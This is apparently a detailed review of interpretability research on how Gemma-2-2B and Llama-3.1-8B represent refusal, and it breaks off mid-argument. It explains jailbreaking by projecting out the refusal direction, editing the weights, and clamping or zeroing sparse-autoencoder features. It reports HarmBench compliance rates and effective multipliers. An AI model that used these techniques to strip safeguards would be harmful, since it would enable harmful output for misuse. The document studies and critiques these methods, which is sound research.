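# Refusal features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and what jailbreaks do to them

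## Background: the refusal direction and sparse autoencoders

A chat model refuses when it declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that". Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or bomb instructions. Users have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts or changes to the model's internals that make it comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain behaviours such as refusal from a neural network's internal activity.

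Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using two open chat models from 2024, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They posted the paper in May 2025 and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They claim that both models represent harm and refusal as separate sets of internal features, that the harm features drive the refusal features, and that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal features. They also claim that a simple classifier using only the refusal features does better than one using the model's whole internal state on disguised harmful prompts of a kind missing from its training data.

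### Refusal and the residual stream

Developers make a chat model in two stages. First they train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on an enormous amount of text, which gives the base model. Then they fine-tune it on instructions and human preferences, and refusal appears at this stage. During fine-tuning and afterwards, the software wraps each user message in a fixed template. The special tokens at the end of that template, just before the reply begins, are the chat tokens. At that point the model has processed the whole request but produced none of the reply, so these tokens are a natural place to look for what distinguishes a refusal from an answer.

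Inside the model, each token position carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, in two steps:

h ← h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

In each layer, the attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096. Because layers communicate only through the residual stream, which is a running sum, a researcher can read it at any layer, or change it and observe the effect on later layers.

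### The refusal direction

The study builds on a result from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' June 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that in each one, a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal.

The team had first searched for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons responsible for refusal. Their earlier blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, reports that this search produced only rough outlines. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, because refusal arises only in fine-tuning, which seems to shift activations towards certain regions more than it builds new circuitry. So they looked instead for one intermediate quantity that all sorts of harmful requests would raise, and that would then trigger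 refusal.

Their method is very simple. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the chat tokens. For a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

This gives one candidate direction per layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind. They kept those that induced refusal when added to harmless prompts and whose removal left the output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. From these, they chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers. A direction that late in the network may represent little more than the word "I", which begins many refusals, so removing it might block that word without blocking refusal.

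Removal is a projection. Scale r to length one, measure how much of h lies along it, and subtract that part:

h' = h − (h·r) r

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the average state was (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with state h = (5, 5) has a component along r of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and removing it leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A harmless prompt with state (2, 1) has a component of 2, and removing it leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6). The two states differed only along r, so later layers can't distinguish them after the projection. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to the harmless state (2, 1) gives (5, 5), the harmful prompt's original state.

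In the experiments, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, but added it at only one layer, the one it came from. (The removal formula printed in the paper by Yeo and colleagues subtracts a single number from a vector. Their text describes the projection above, so this is probably a misprint.)

Removing the direction suppressed refusals and adding it induced them, though not equally well in every model. One measure is the log-odds that the reply opens with a typical refusal token. In Llama-3 8B, the average was −9.7 over harmful prompts with the direction removed (a probability of about 0.006%) and +7.7 over harmless prompts with it added (about 99.95%). The averages for Gemma 2B, from the first Gemma generation, were −14.4 and +6.7. In Llama-3 70B, however, the average with the direction added was only +0.13, barely better than even odds. These figures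 somewhat overstate the direction's effect because they come from the same prompts used to select it.

HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own classifier for judging replies, is a harder test. For this test, Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction by editing the model's weights, which is mathematically equivalent to projecting it out at every step. The table gives the percentage of 159 requests that each model fulfilled. A system prompt is the standing instruction placed before the user's message.

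| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. Under that prompt, the largest Llama-2 model fulfilled hardly any requests, with or without the refusal direction. The prompt's wording alone doesn't explain this, because the same prompt lowered the share of requests Qwen 7B fulfilled only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Researchers still disagree about whether refusal depends on one direction or several.

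General ability barely declined. Llama-3 8B went from 65.8% to 65.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 75.9% to 74.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Scores on it fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. This is not very surprising, because its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

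Neither Gemma-2-2B nor Llama-3.1-8B was among the 13 models, although their immediate predecessors were. Yeo and colleagues therefore computed their own refusal directions, from layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama.

### What the direction leaves open

A researcher can use the refusal direction to measure how far a model's state leans towards refusal, but not why. In the two-dimensional example, the states (5, 5) and (1, 8) both have a component of 7 along r, even though they could represent quite different requests. If a jailbreak reduces that component to 2, the researcher can tell that refusal has weakened but can't tell which part of the request stopped contributing to it.

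Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what the vector does, and allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. In their earlier post, they also acknowledged that they did not know how the model computes the direction from harmful text, and suggested using sparse features to find out. Yeo and colleagues took on roughly that project.

### Sparse autoencoders

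Individual neurons are awkward units for this purpose, because many of them respond in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

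h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M + b + ε

Each d is a dictionary vector, or feature. Each a is that feature's activation on the current token, which is never negative and nearly always zero. The vector b is a constant bias, and ε is the error, the part of h that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. An encoder computes the activations from h in one step, and a decoder multiplies each feature by its activation and adds the results to b. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and using many features at once. Using fewer features tends to increase the error, so every SAE is a compromise between accuracy and sparsity.

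An SAE learns its features without labels. Afterwards, a language model typically labels each feature by reading the text on which it is most active and writing a short description. Yeo and colleagues distrust these labels for choosing features, because a plausible description may not match what the feature does in the model, so they rely on interventions instead.

The equation also shows how an SAE could fill the gap. Take the dot product of both sides with the unit vector r:

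h·r = a₁(d₁·r) + a₂(d₂·r) + … + b·r + ε·r

The lean towards refusal now splits into contributions from individual features. Suppose the toy model's dictionary has a "weapon" feature along (1, 0) and a "caution" feature along (0, 1). Ignoring bias and error, the state (5, 5) gets 3 of its 7 units from "weapon" and 4 from "caution", while (1, 8) gets 0.6 from "weapon" and 6.4 from "caution". A researcher can then turn down one feature at a time and check whether the model still refuses.

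### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computation, and the study used two public collections. One is *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which Google DeepMind released. It has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Producing it took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Every layer of the 2B model has SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and three layers also have SAEs with about a million.

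In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features.

Yeo and colleagues used only the SAEs for the residual stream. They report dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream for Gemma and 8 times as wide for Llama. The Llama figure matches the smaller release, which has 32,768 features (8 × 4,096). No Gemma release is exactly 32 times as wide. They presumably used the nearest one available at every layer, which has 65,536 features, about 28 times the width of the residual stream.

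The collections also differ in how they keep activations sparse. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token. The alternative, Top-K, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four features have raw values of 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.1, JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 for each feature keeps the last two, while Top-K with K set to 3 keeps the last three.

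Yeo and colleagues describe Llama Scope as a Top-K collection and suggest that this is why simpler search methods did better on Llama than on Gemma. Llama Scope was built by He and colleagues, who trained the SAEs with Top-K but then converted them to JumpReLU. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAEs, lists the layer-4 release as JumpReLU on its page *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*. The conversion weakens Yeo and colleagues' explanation, because any advantage would have to come from the Top-K training and survive the change to JumpReLU.

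*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a newer set of tools, Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Both collections contain SAEs trained on base models, but models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. These SAEs could therefore lack the refusal features the study needed.

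Earlier evidence mostly suggested that SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, reports that base SAEs did about as well as chat SAEs when inserted into the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The base SAEs failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B and on tokens with abnormally large activations, such as the marker that opens every text, which Yeo and colleagues leave out. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it.

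Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. On text written by the chat model, SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but they reproduced the activations less faithfully. The researchers guessed that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Refusal could easily be one of these chat-specific features, and the average loss would barely change if the SAEs missed it.

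Yeo and colleagues ran a more targeted check on Gemma-2-2B. They continued training the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 12 to 16 on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the resulting SAEs with the originals. The table shows the range of the model's prediction loss across the five layers with each kind of SAE inserted.

| Text | No SAE | Base SAE | Chat SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
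| General text (the Pile) | 2.859 | 2.987–3.173 | 2.934–3.188 |
| Harmful prompts with chat tokens | 5.646 | 5.365–5.635 | 5.625–5.792 |
| The model's replies to harmless requests | 0.299 | 0.424–0.478 | 0.321–0.335 |

The base and chat SAEs perform similarly on the first two kinds of text, but the base SAEs add about five times as much loss on the model's own replies. Yeo and colleagues consider this gap unimportant because they select features from the prompt, not the reply. However, their interventions continue while the model writes its reply.

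Yeo and colleagues also passed the refusal direction through both kinds of SAE. The chat SAE's output had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original direction (an angle of about 11 degrees), and the base SAE's had 0.86 (about 31 degrees). The base SAE therefore misses roughly a quarter of the direction's squared length. They still use the base SAEs in their main experiments and leave a search with chat-trained SAEs to future work. They did not repeat the check on Llama.

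## Finding the features that cause refusal

Yeo and colleagues used one dictionary per layer, which gave them roughly 1.7 million features to search in Gemma and 1 million in Llama. They wanted a small set that is faithful to refusal, meaning that turning the features up makes the model refuse more and turning them down makes it comply more. They used the refusal direction to narrow the search and a gradient-based score to rank the remaining features. They then tested the top-ranked features by changing them while the model wrote a full reply.

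### Choosing 20 features

The candidates are the 10 features in each layer whose dictionary vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction. This gives 260 candidates in Gemma and 320 in Llama. The number 10 was chosen for simplicity and was not tuned.

The ranking step is a shortcut for an older technique, activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, say a request for bomb instructions and a request for a cake recipe. The researcher then copies one internal value from the cake run into the bomb run and checks how far the output moves towards a helpful answer. Repeating this for every feature is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

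effect ≈ (a₂ − a₁) × average slope of m

Here a₁ is the feature's activation in the harmful run and a₂ its activation in the other run. The quantity m is the probability of the compliant reply's first token minus the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. The slope is the rate at which m changes with the feature's activation, averaged over 10 points between the two runs. Suppose a feature has activation 5 in the harmful run and 1 in the other, and the average slope is −0.05. Its score is (1 − 5) × (−0.05) = 0.2, so lowering its activation from 5 to 1 should raise m by 0.2, towards compliance.

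Patching swaps values position by position, so the two prompts need to be about equally long, and most harmful prompts have no harmless counterpart of the same length. Yeo and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same harmful prompt twice, the second time with the refusal direction removed. They averaged each feature's score over the prompt's tokens and kept the top 20 features. Each prompt therefore gets its own set, although averaging over a whole dataset gives a shared set.

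Neither half of the method works reliably alone. When Yeo and colleagues used attribution patching on Gemma without the restricted pool, the top features often concerned topics such as creativity or programming syntax. The attribution score depends only on two candidate first tokens, and a feature can affect the choice between them without having much to do with refusal. Choosing the 20 features closest to the refusal direction, with no attribution step, worked on Llama but failed on Gemma. Yeo and colleagues suspect that this tends to select features from layers near the one the direction came from. Closeness also doesn't show that a feature affects the response, since a feature can point along the refusal direction and be inactive on the prompt.

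### Clamping the features

To test a set, the team multiplied each feature's activation by a constant c at every token, including the tokens of the reply. If a feature has activation a and dictionary vector d, the residual stream becomes

h' = h + (c − 1) a d

For an activation of 5 and a multiplier of −3, the new activation is −15. The residual stream contained +5d and now contains −15d, a shift of −20d. Deleting the feature would have shifted it by only −5d. An inactive feature stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

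Because the edit only adds a difference to h, the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends this kind of edit because it separates the feature's effect from the effect of reconstruction error. However, the edited state may still be one the model would never reach naturally, a caveat the survey also gives. It applies here because SAE activations are never negative, so −15 is well outside their normal range.

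Yeo and colleagues tried the method on 100 prompts from each of three collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They compared four ways of choosing features: closeness to the refusal direction, attribution patching, the two combined, and the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. They used removing the refusal direction as the upper bound, because they regard feature methods as attempts to approximate it. Removing the direction also had the advantage of being applied at all layers, whereas they clamped features only in the layers where the search had found them. The combined search produced effective sets of features in both models, while attribution patching alone mostly did poorly.

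The sweep of the multiplier on Gemma shows how strong the intervention had to be. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, included to detect general damage to the model.

| Multiplier | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak score | 29 | 55 | 68 | 75 | 70 |
| ARC accuracy | 73 | 73 | 73 | 71 | 69 |

They settled on multipliers of −3 for Gemma and −1 for Llama, which is more sensitive. At −1 the shift is twice the feature's contribution, and at −3 it is four times that contribution. Much of the effect in Gemma therefore comes from pushing the model away from refusal, not just from removing what the features contributed. This is good evidence that the features can control refusal, but weaker evidence about how much an ordinary refusal depends on them.

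The method has also worked for another team. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied it to the newer Gemma-3-1B and got unsafe replies to an average of 41.4% of prompts across four benchmarks, compared with 33.9% when they removed the refusal direction and 6.7% with no intervention.

### Judging the replies

A model can stop refusing without complying with the request. When Yeo and colleagues used a multiplier of −5 on Llama, one reply just repeated the word "the". Another answered a request about an illegal business with bland advice on starting a home-based business. A judge that checks for stock refusal phrases would count both as jailbreaks.

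The team also rejected Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, but described its errors inconsistently. The main text says it often gives incoherent replies low risk scores, but the appendix says it often flags nonsense as unsafe. The team instead used the HarmBench classifier, which has instructions to discount irrelevant and harmless output.

An experiment on another model shows how much this choice matters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes steering Qwen3-4B with single features and counting refusals by phrase matching. The model refused 68.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Adding a randomly chosen feature cut this to 2.3%, apparently by disrupting the model in general. Judged by phrase matching alone, that random feature would appear to control refusal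 strongly.

### Side effects

The table compares how the two interventions affect general ability. GSM8K and ARC scores are percentages. The last two rows give prediction loss (lower is better) on the model's own replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| | Unmodified | Direction removed | Features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 62.2 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemma, ARC | 73.7 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
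| Llama, GSM8K | 83.7 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama, ARC | 81.7 | 81.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemma, loss | 0.291 | 0.337 | 0.310 |
| Llama, loss | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.224 |

Clamping harms Gemma less than removing the direction does, but it harms Llama more, raising the loss by 0.079 compared with 0.005 for direction removal. Yeo and colleagues suggest that Llama's larger size makes it harder to intervene without side effects, but the two models also differ in training and in their SAEs, so this is only a guess. Choosing features by activation difference was much worse for Gemma, whose GSM8K score fell to 23.2.

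The features can also cause models to refuse harmless prompts. They barely activate on such prompts, so multiplying their activations does little, and the team instead set the activations directly to a positive value. Both models then refused ordinary Alpaca instructions, although large values soon made Llama's text degenerate. In the Qwen3 experiment, the chosen refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 3.2% to 51.6%.

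Side effects of this sort are common when researchers steer with SAE features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same SAE collections. Duan could partly predict how much steering a feature would disturb other features from its geometry and activity, but the useful predictors differed between models and were weakest in Gemma. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work by Ronge and colleagues, who found that the effects of steering Llama 3.1 varied a lot with layer, strength and context.

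### Limits of the search

Yeo and colleagues chose the features and computed the refusal direction using the same prompts they tested on. They explain that they wanted to learn which method best locates the causes of refusal, not whether a fixed set of features works on new prompts. That is reasonable, but the jailbreak scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the features generalize.

A more basic limit is that the method uses the refusal direction twice, to define the pool of candidates and to create the comparison run for attribution patching, in which the direction is removed. The search can therefore split the direction into parts but can't find a refusal mechanism far from it. The team acknowledges that the result depends on how good the direction is, and that a set of 20 features may leave out others that matter.

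Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on what lies outside the pool. They chose features by how much more often each one fires on harmful prompts that the model refuses than on harmless prompts that it answers. Adding the average vector of the top 10 made Gemma-2-9B and a Llama model refuse almost everything, while random features had much weaker effects. When they rebuilt the refusal direction from such features, its cosine similarity to the original was typically 0.85 to 0.97. So a search that ignores closeness to the refusal direction still ends up near it, which gives some support to Yeo and colleagues' approach.

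Joad and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining requests that are incomplete or that treat the model as a person. After they removed the safety-related direction, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of these requests. Searching near that direction therefore seems a sensible way to find the features that cause refusals of harmful requests, but it is less suitable for explaining refusal in general.

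Relying on the first token is also risky. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down a small model's refusal direction with an SAE and finds features for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produces the refusal's opening token, and that token carries the causal effect. If Gemma and Llama work similarly, a score based on "I" will favour features that shape the wording of a refusal over features involved in deciding to refuse. Yeo and colleagues' test on full replies only partly guards against this, because blocking the usual opening can change the rest of the reply.

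Even a clean intervention doesn't establish which mechanism the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model had not been using. Removing a feature that the model does use may also have no effect if another pathway can produce the same answer.

### Backup features

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, studies spare pathways in the same two models using 861 harmful prompts. The paper appeared online in September 2025 and in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

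This time they set features to zero instead of giving them negative values. For each prompt, they zeroed the 10 features per layer closest to the refusal direction, then 20, and so on until the model complied, up to a limit of 200 per layer in Gemma. In Llama they stopped at 10 because zeroing more produced gibberish. They then pruned each set by testing random blocks of five features and discarding the blocks that barely affected the probability of "I". Zeroing the remaining features jailbroke 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen active features jailbroke five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

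Across all prompts, the pruned sets contained 2,538 distinct features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. These numbers mostly reflect the size of the starting pools. Llama's pool had 110 features, 10 in each of 11 layers, so every candidate survived pruning on at least one prompt. Gemma's pool had up to 200 features in each of about 14 layers, or about 2,800 in total, and about nine-tenths of them survived on at least one prompt. Pruning may well produce short lists for single prompts, but it did not isolate a small group of features that causes refusal across prompts.

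Many of these "critical" features (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing, but when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the intervention, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Their explanation is that zeroing the active features causes inactive ones in later layers to activate and restore the refusal, a kind of self-repair that interpretability researchers call the hydra effect.

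The explanation is more convincing for Gemma than for Llama. In Llama, 74% of the silent features switched on at special tokens once the active ones were gone, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens every text. No tokens come before that marker, so its state is the same whatever the user asks. Features that switch on there must be reacting to the intervention, which also alters the opening marker, rather than to the harmful request. Yeo and colleagues had left this token out of their own search. In Gemma, the features switched on at a wide range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity on the opening marker.

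Prakash and colleagues also turned up the silent features at the opening marker while asking harmless questions. Gemma began to give warnings and refusals, and once called meditation illegal. Llama mostly broke down into repetition, with an occasional "no". Removing features had also damaged Llama more than Gemma, raising its average loss on general text from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. Some of what looks like a backup system in Llama could be a side effect of this damage.

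To find more features, the team trained a factorization machine to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This type of classifier weighs pairs of features as well as single ones. The added features brought the totals to 2,702 in Gemma and 556 in Llama, but the jailbreak rate fell slightly in Gemma, to 31%, and substantially in Llama, to 57%. Removing only the newly added features jailbroke 330 of 372 prompts on Llama and eight on Gemma. The two models seem to organize any redundancy differently.

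The number of features needed to control refusal depends on the intervention, which makes it hard to identify one definitive set. Pushing 20 features per prompt far below zero is enough much of the time. Simply removing features required far larger starting pools in Gemma and still jailbroke only a third of the prompts. The 20 features are therefore a convenient set of controls, not the full mechanism behind refusal.

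### Can people read the features?

The features in the follow-up are not easy to interpret either. Prakash and colleagues count 26 of Llama's 110 features and 477 of Gemma's 2,538 as having labels about programming or punctuation, although they write that a majority do. Only 7 features in Llama and 76 in Gemma are about harm, violence or safety. More than half of Llama's features are classed as "miscellaneous".

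The team also asked three people to match Llama features to five kinds of unsafe request, such as privacy violations and misinformation. The annotators saw each feature's automatic label and the texts that activate it most. Their majority choice agreed with labels based on the feature's activity only 13.42% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the sample of 70 features included 30 random controls, and the activity-based labels assigned a feature to every category in which it fired at all. Of the 23 random features that fired on any category, 15 fired on all five, and an annotator who saw nothing harmful in one of these may have been right.

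Other work gives clearer reasons to distrust the labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label don't activate it, because it responds specifically to the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same features on several sets of prompts. It labelled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime, but labelled the same feature as transcribing attached media on prompts the model lacks the ability to fulfil. *DECODE* (2026) notes that there is no correct label to check against, and that different labelling systems often give the same feature contradictory labels.

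The dictionaries are also open to doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which one half stays frozen at random values. When a classifier may use five features to detect a concept, the partly random versions do only 3–8% worse. A feature could therefore track a concept, and even have a sensible label, without reflecting much of what the SAE learned about the model. Yeo and colleagues were right to choose their features by intervention and read the labels afterwards. But their description of the refusal features as being about caution and approval depends on those labels, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that clamping the features changes what the model does.

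## From harm features to refusal features

The search returns 20 features but doesn't show which ones detect that a request is harmful and which ones make the model refuse it. Yeo and colleagues wanted to separate the two kinds and find out whether one drives the other. If it does, a model could comply with a harmful request either because it fails to detect the harm or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse.

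### Splitting the features by overlap

Yeo and colleagues distrust automatic labels, so they sorted the features by how many categories of harmful question each one appears in. From CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, they kept the seven categories that the models refuse more than 80% of the time: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. They ran the search once per category, which gave seven sets of 20 features for each model. The refusal features are those that appear in all seven sets: 7 for Gemma and 10 for Llama. The remaining features in each set, 13 for Gemma and 10 for Llama, are that category's harm features.

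Questions about fraud and violence use different concepts but lead to the same response, so a feature that matters for all seven categories is probably close to the refusal itself. To test this, the team clamped either the harm features or the refusal features while holding the other group at its original values. (The paper gives the multiplier as 3 for both models, presumably meaning −3, since the aim was to suppress refusal.) Clamping the refusal features produced more jailbreaks in every category than clamping harm features from another category. More surprisingly, it also produced more than clamping the category's own harm features, which had very little effect in Llama.

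In this test, the team held the refusal features fixed while clamping the harm features. If harm features work only by raising refusal features, clamping them should then have no effect, which is roughly what happened in Llama. In Gemma the harm features had more effect, so some of their influence probably bypasses the seven shared features. But the Llama result could also mean that the harm features have nothing to do with refusal, so the team needed a second test in which the refusal features were free to respond.

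### Why refusal features peak on the chat tokens

The second test measures the refusal features on the chat tokens that follow the request, where they are most active. "How do I make a cake" and "how do I make a bomb" produce the same activations until the last word. The chat tokens are the same in every conversation, so any difference between two prompts there must come from attention to the request. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the features are most active there because fine-tuning with the chat template taught the model to start every reply, including refusals, from this position.

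Without the final chat tokens, both models refused much less often and their refusal features were much less active. However, the drop in refusals may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of the refusal features.

Harm features often fire on the relevant word in the request. For example, one labelled "risky behaviour" fires on "overdosing". But the team chose such examples from outside the chat tokens because harm features tend to be strongly active on those tokens too, so position doesn't neatly separate them from refusal features.

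### Clamping harm and measuring refusal

The measure for the second test is the suppression rate:

suppression rate = (A_before − A_after) / A_before

Here A is the activation of the refusal features on the chat tokens. If A falls from 8 to 4, the suppression rate is 0.5. A rate of 0 means the activation did not change, and a rate of 1 means it fell to zero.

Yeo and colleagues clamped the harm features with a multiplier of −3 and recorded the suppression rate and the drop in the probability that the reply begins with "I". As a control, they clamped 100 times as many randomly chosen features. The table gives averages over the seven categories.

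| Model | Features clamped | Suppression rate | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In both models, clamping the harm features roughly halves the activity of the refusal features. This is the main evidence that harm drives refusal, and it is fairly good evidence that the harm features can influence the refusal features. It is weaker evidence of how much they normally do. The clamp uses a multiplier of −3, which changes the harm features four times as much as deleting them would. If the response were proportional, deletion would suppress the refusal features by only about 0.12 in Gemma and 0.13 in Llama. The response is unlikely to be exactly proportional, but much of the measured suppression may depend on the size of the multiplier.

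The control is also weaker than its size suggests, because most SAE features are inactive on any given token and clamping inactive features changes nothing. A stricter control would use random features that are active on the same prompts, as Prakash and colleagues did in their follow-up. Even with the weaker control, random features account for more than a third of the suppression in Llama, although they barely change the probability of "I".

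It would also have helped to run the test in reverse, by clamping the refusal features and measuring the harm features. Harm features in earlier layers should stay the same, but any "harm" features in later layers would probably change. Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by category, not by layer, so the sorting alone doesn't show that harm features come first.

### What the labels mean

Under Yeo and colleagues' rule, a feature counts as a refusal feature if it appears in all seven sets, whatever it represents, so one that responded to harm in general would qualify. Joad and colleagues found features of roughly this kind in Gemma-2-9B, where the ones that recurred across their datasets got labels such as "harmful content requests" and "prohibited/illicit content". The rule could also class a refusal feature as a harm feature. For example, a feature for a legal disclaimer might shape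 the refusal but matter only when the model declines certain requests.

The rule also depends on the choice of categories. A feature shared by six of the seven counts as a harm feature, and some categories overlap, such as illegal activity and fraud. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that several harm features span categories, with labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences". They speculate that there may be intermediate steps, from harm to legality to consequences to refusal, but did not test this. A technical report on the open model Olmo, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, with experiments by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, also found that types of harm share a structured space but don't converge on a single direction. There may therefore be no sharp line between features for one kind of harm and features for all kinds.

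Similarity to the refusal direction doesn't separate the two groups either. The average cosine similarity is 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features. Two random vectors in Gemma's residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so both groups are clearly related to the direction, and about equally so. The search would produce this result anyway, because it selects only the features closest to the refusal direction.

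That closeness allows a less interesting explanation of the suppression result. The residual stream is a running sum, so suppressing a harm feature in one layer directly lowers any later feature that points in a similar direction, even if the model computes nothing about harm in between. If two features have cosines of 0.19 and 0.23 with the refusal direction and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is only 0.19 × 0.23, or about 0.04, which is too small to matter much. But features in neighbouring layers can have much more in common, so ruling out this explanation would require the cosines between the harm features and the refusal features.

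"Category-specific" and "shared" would be safer names than "harm" and "refusal". The stronger names need support from other methods.

### Features upstream of the refusal direction

Some of that support comes from a two-week research sprint that preceded the study. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, asked how Gemma-2-2B produces its refusal direction. They worked backwards from the direction's strength at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt, and computed its gradient g with respect to the activations at layer 5. For a feature with dictionary vector d, a small addition changes the refusal signal by approximately

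change ≈ (amount added) × (g·d)

Features with a large g·d are therefore good candidates for causes of refusal. This method requires only that later layers turn a feature into the refusal direction, whereas Yeo and colleagues' search requires the feature itself to point along that direction.

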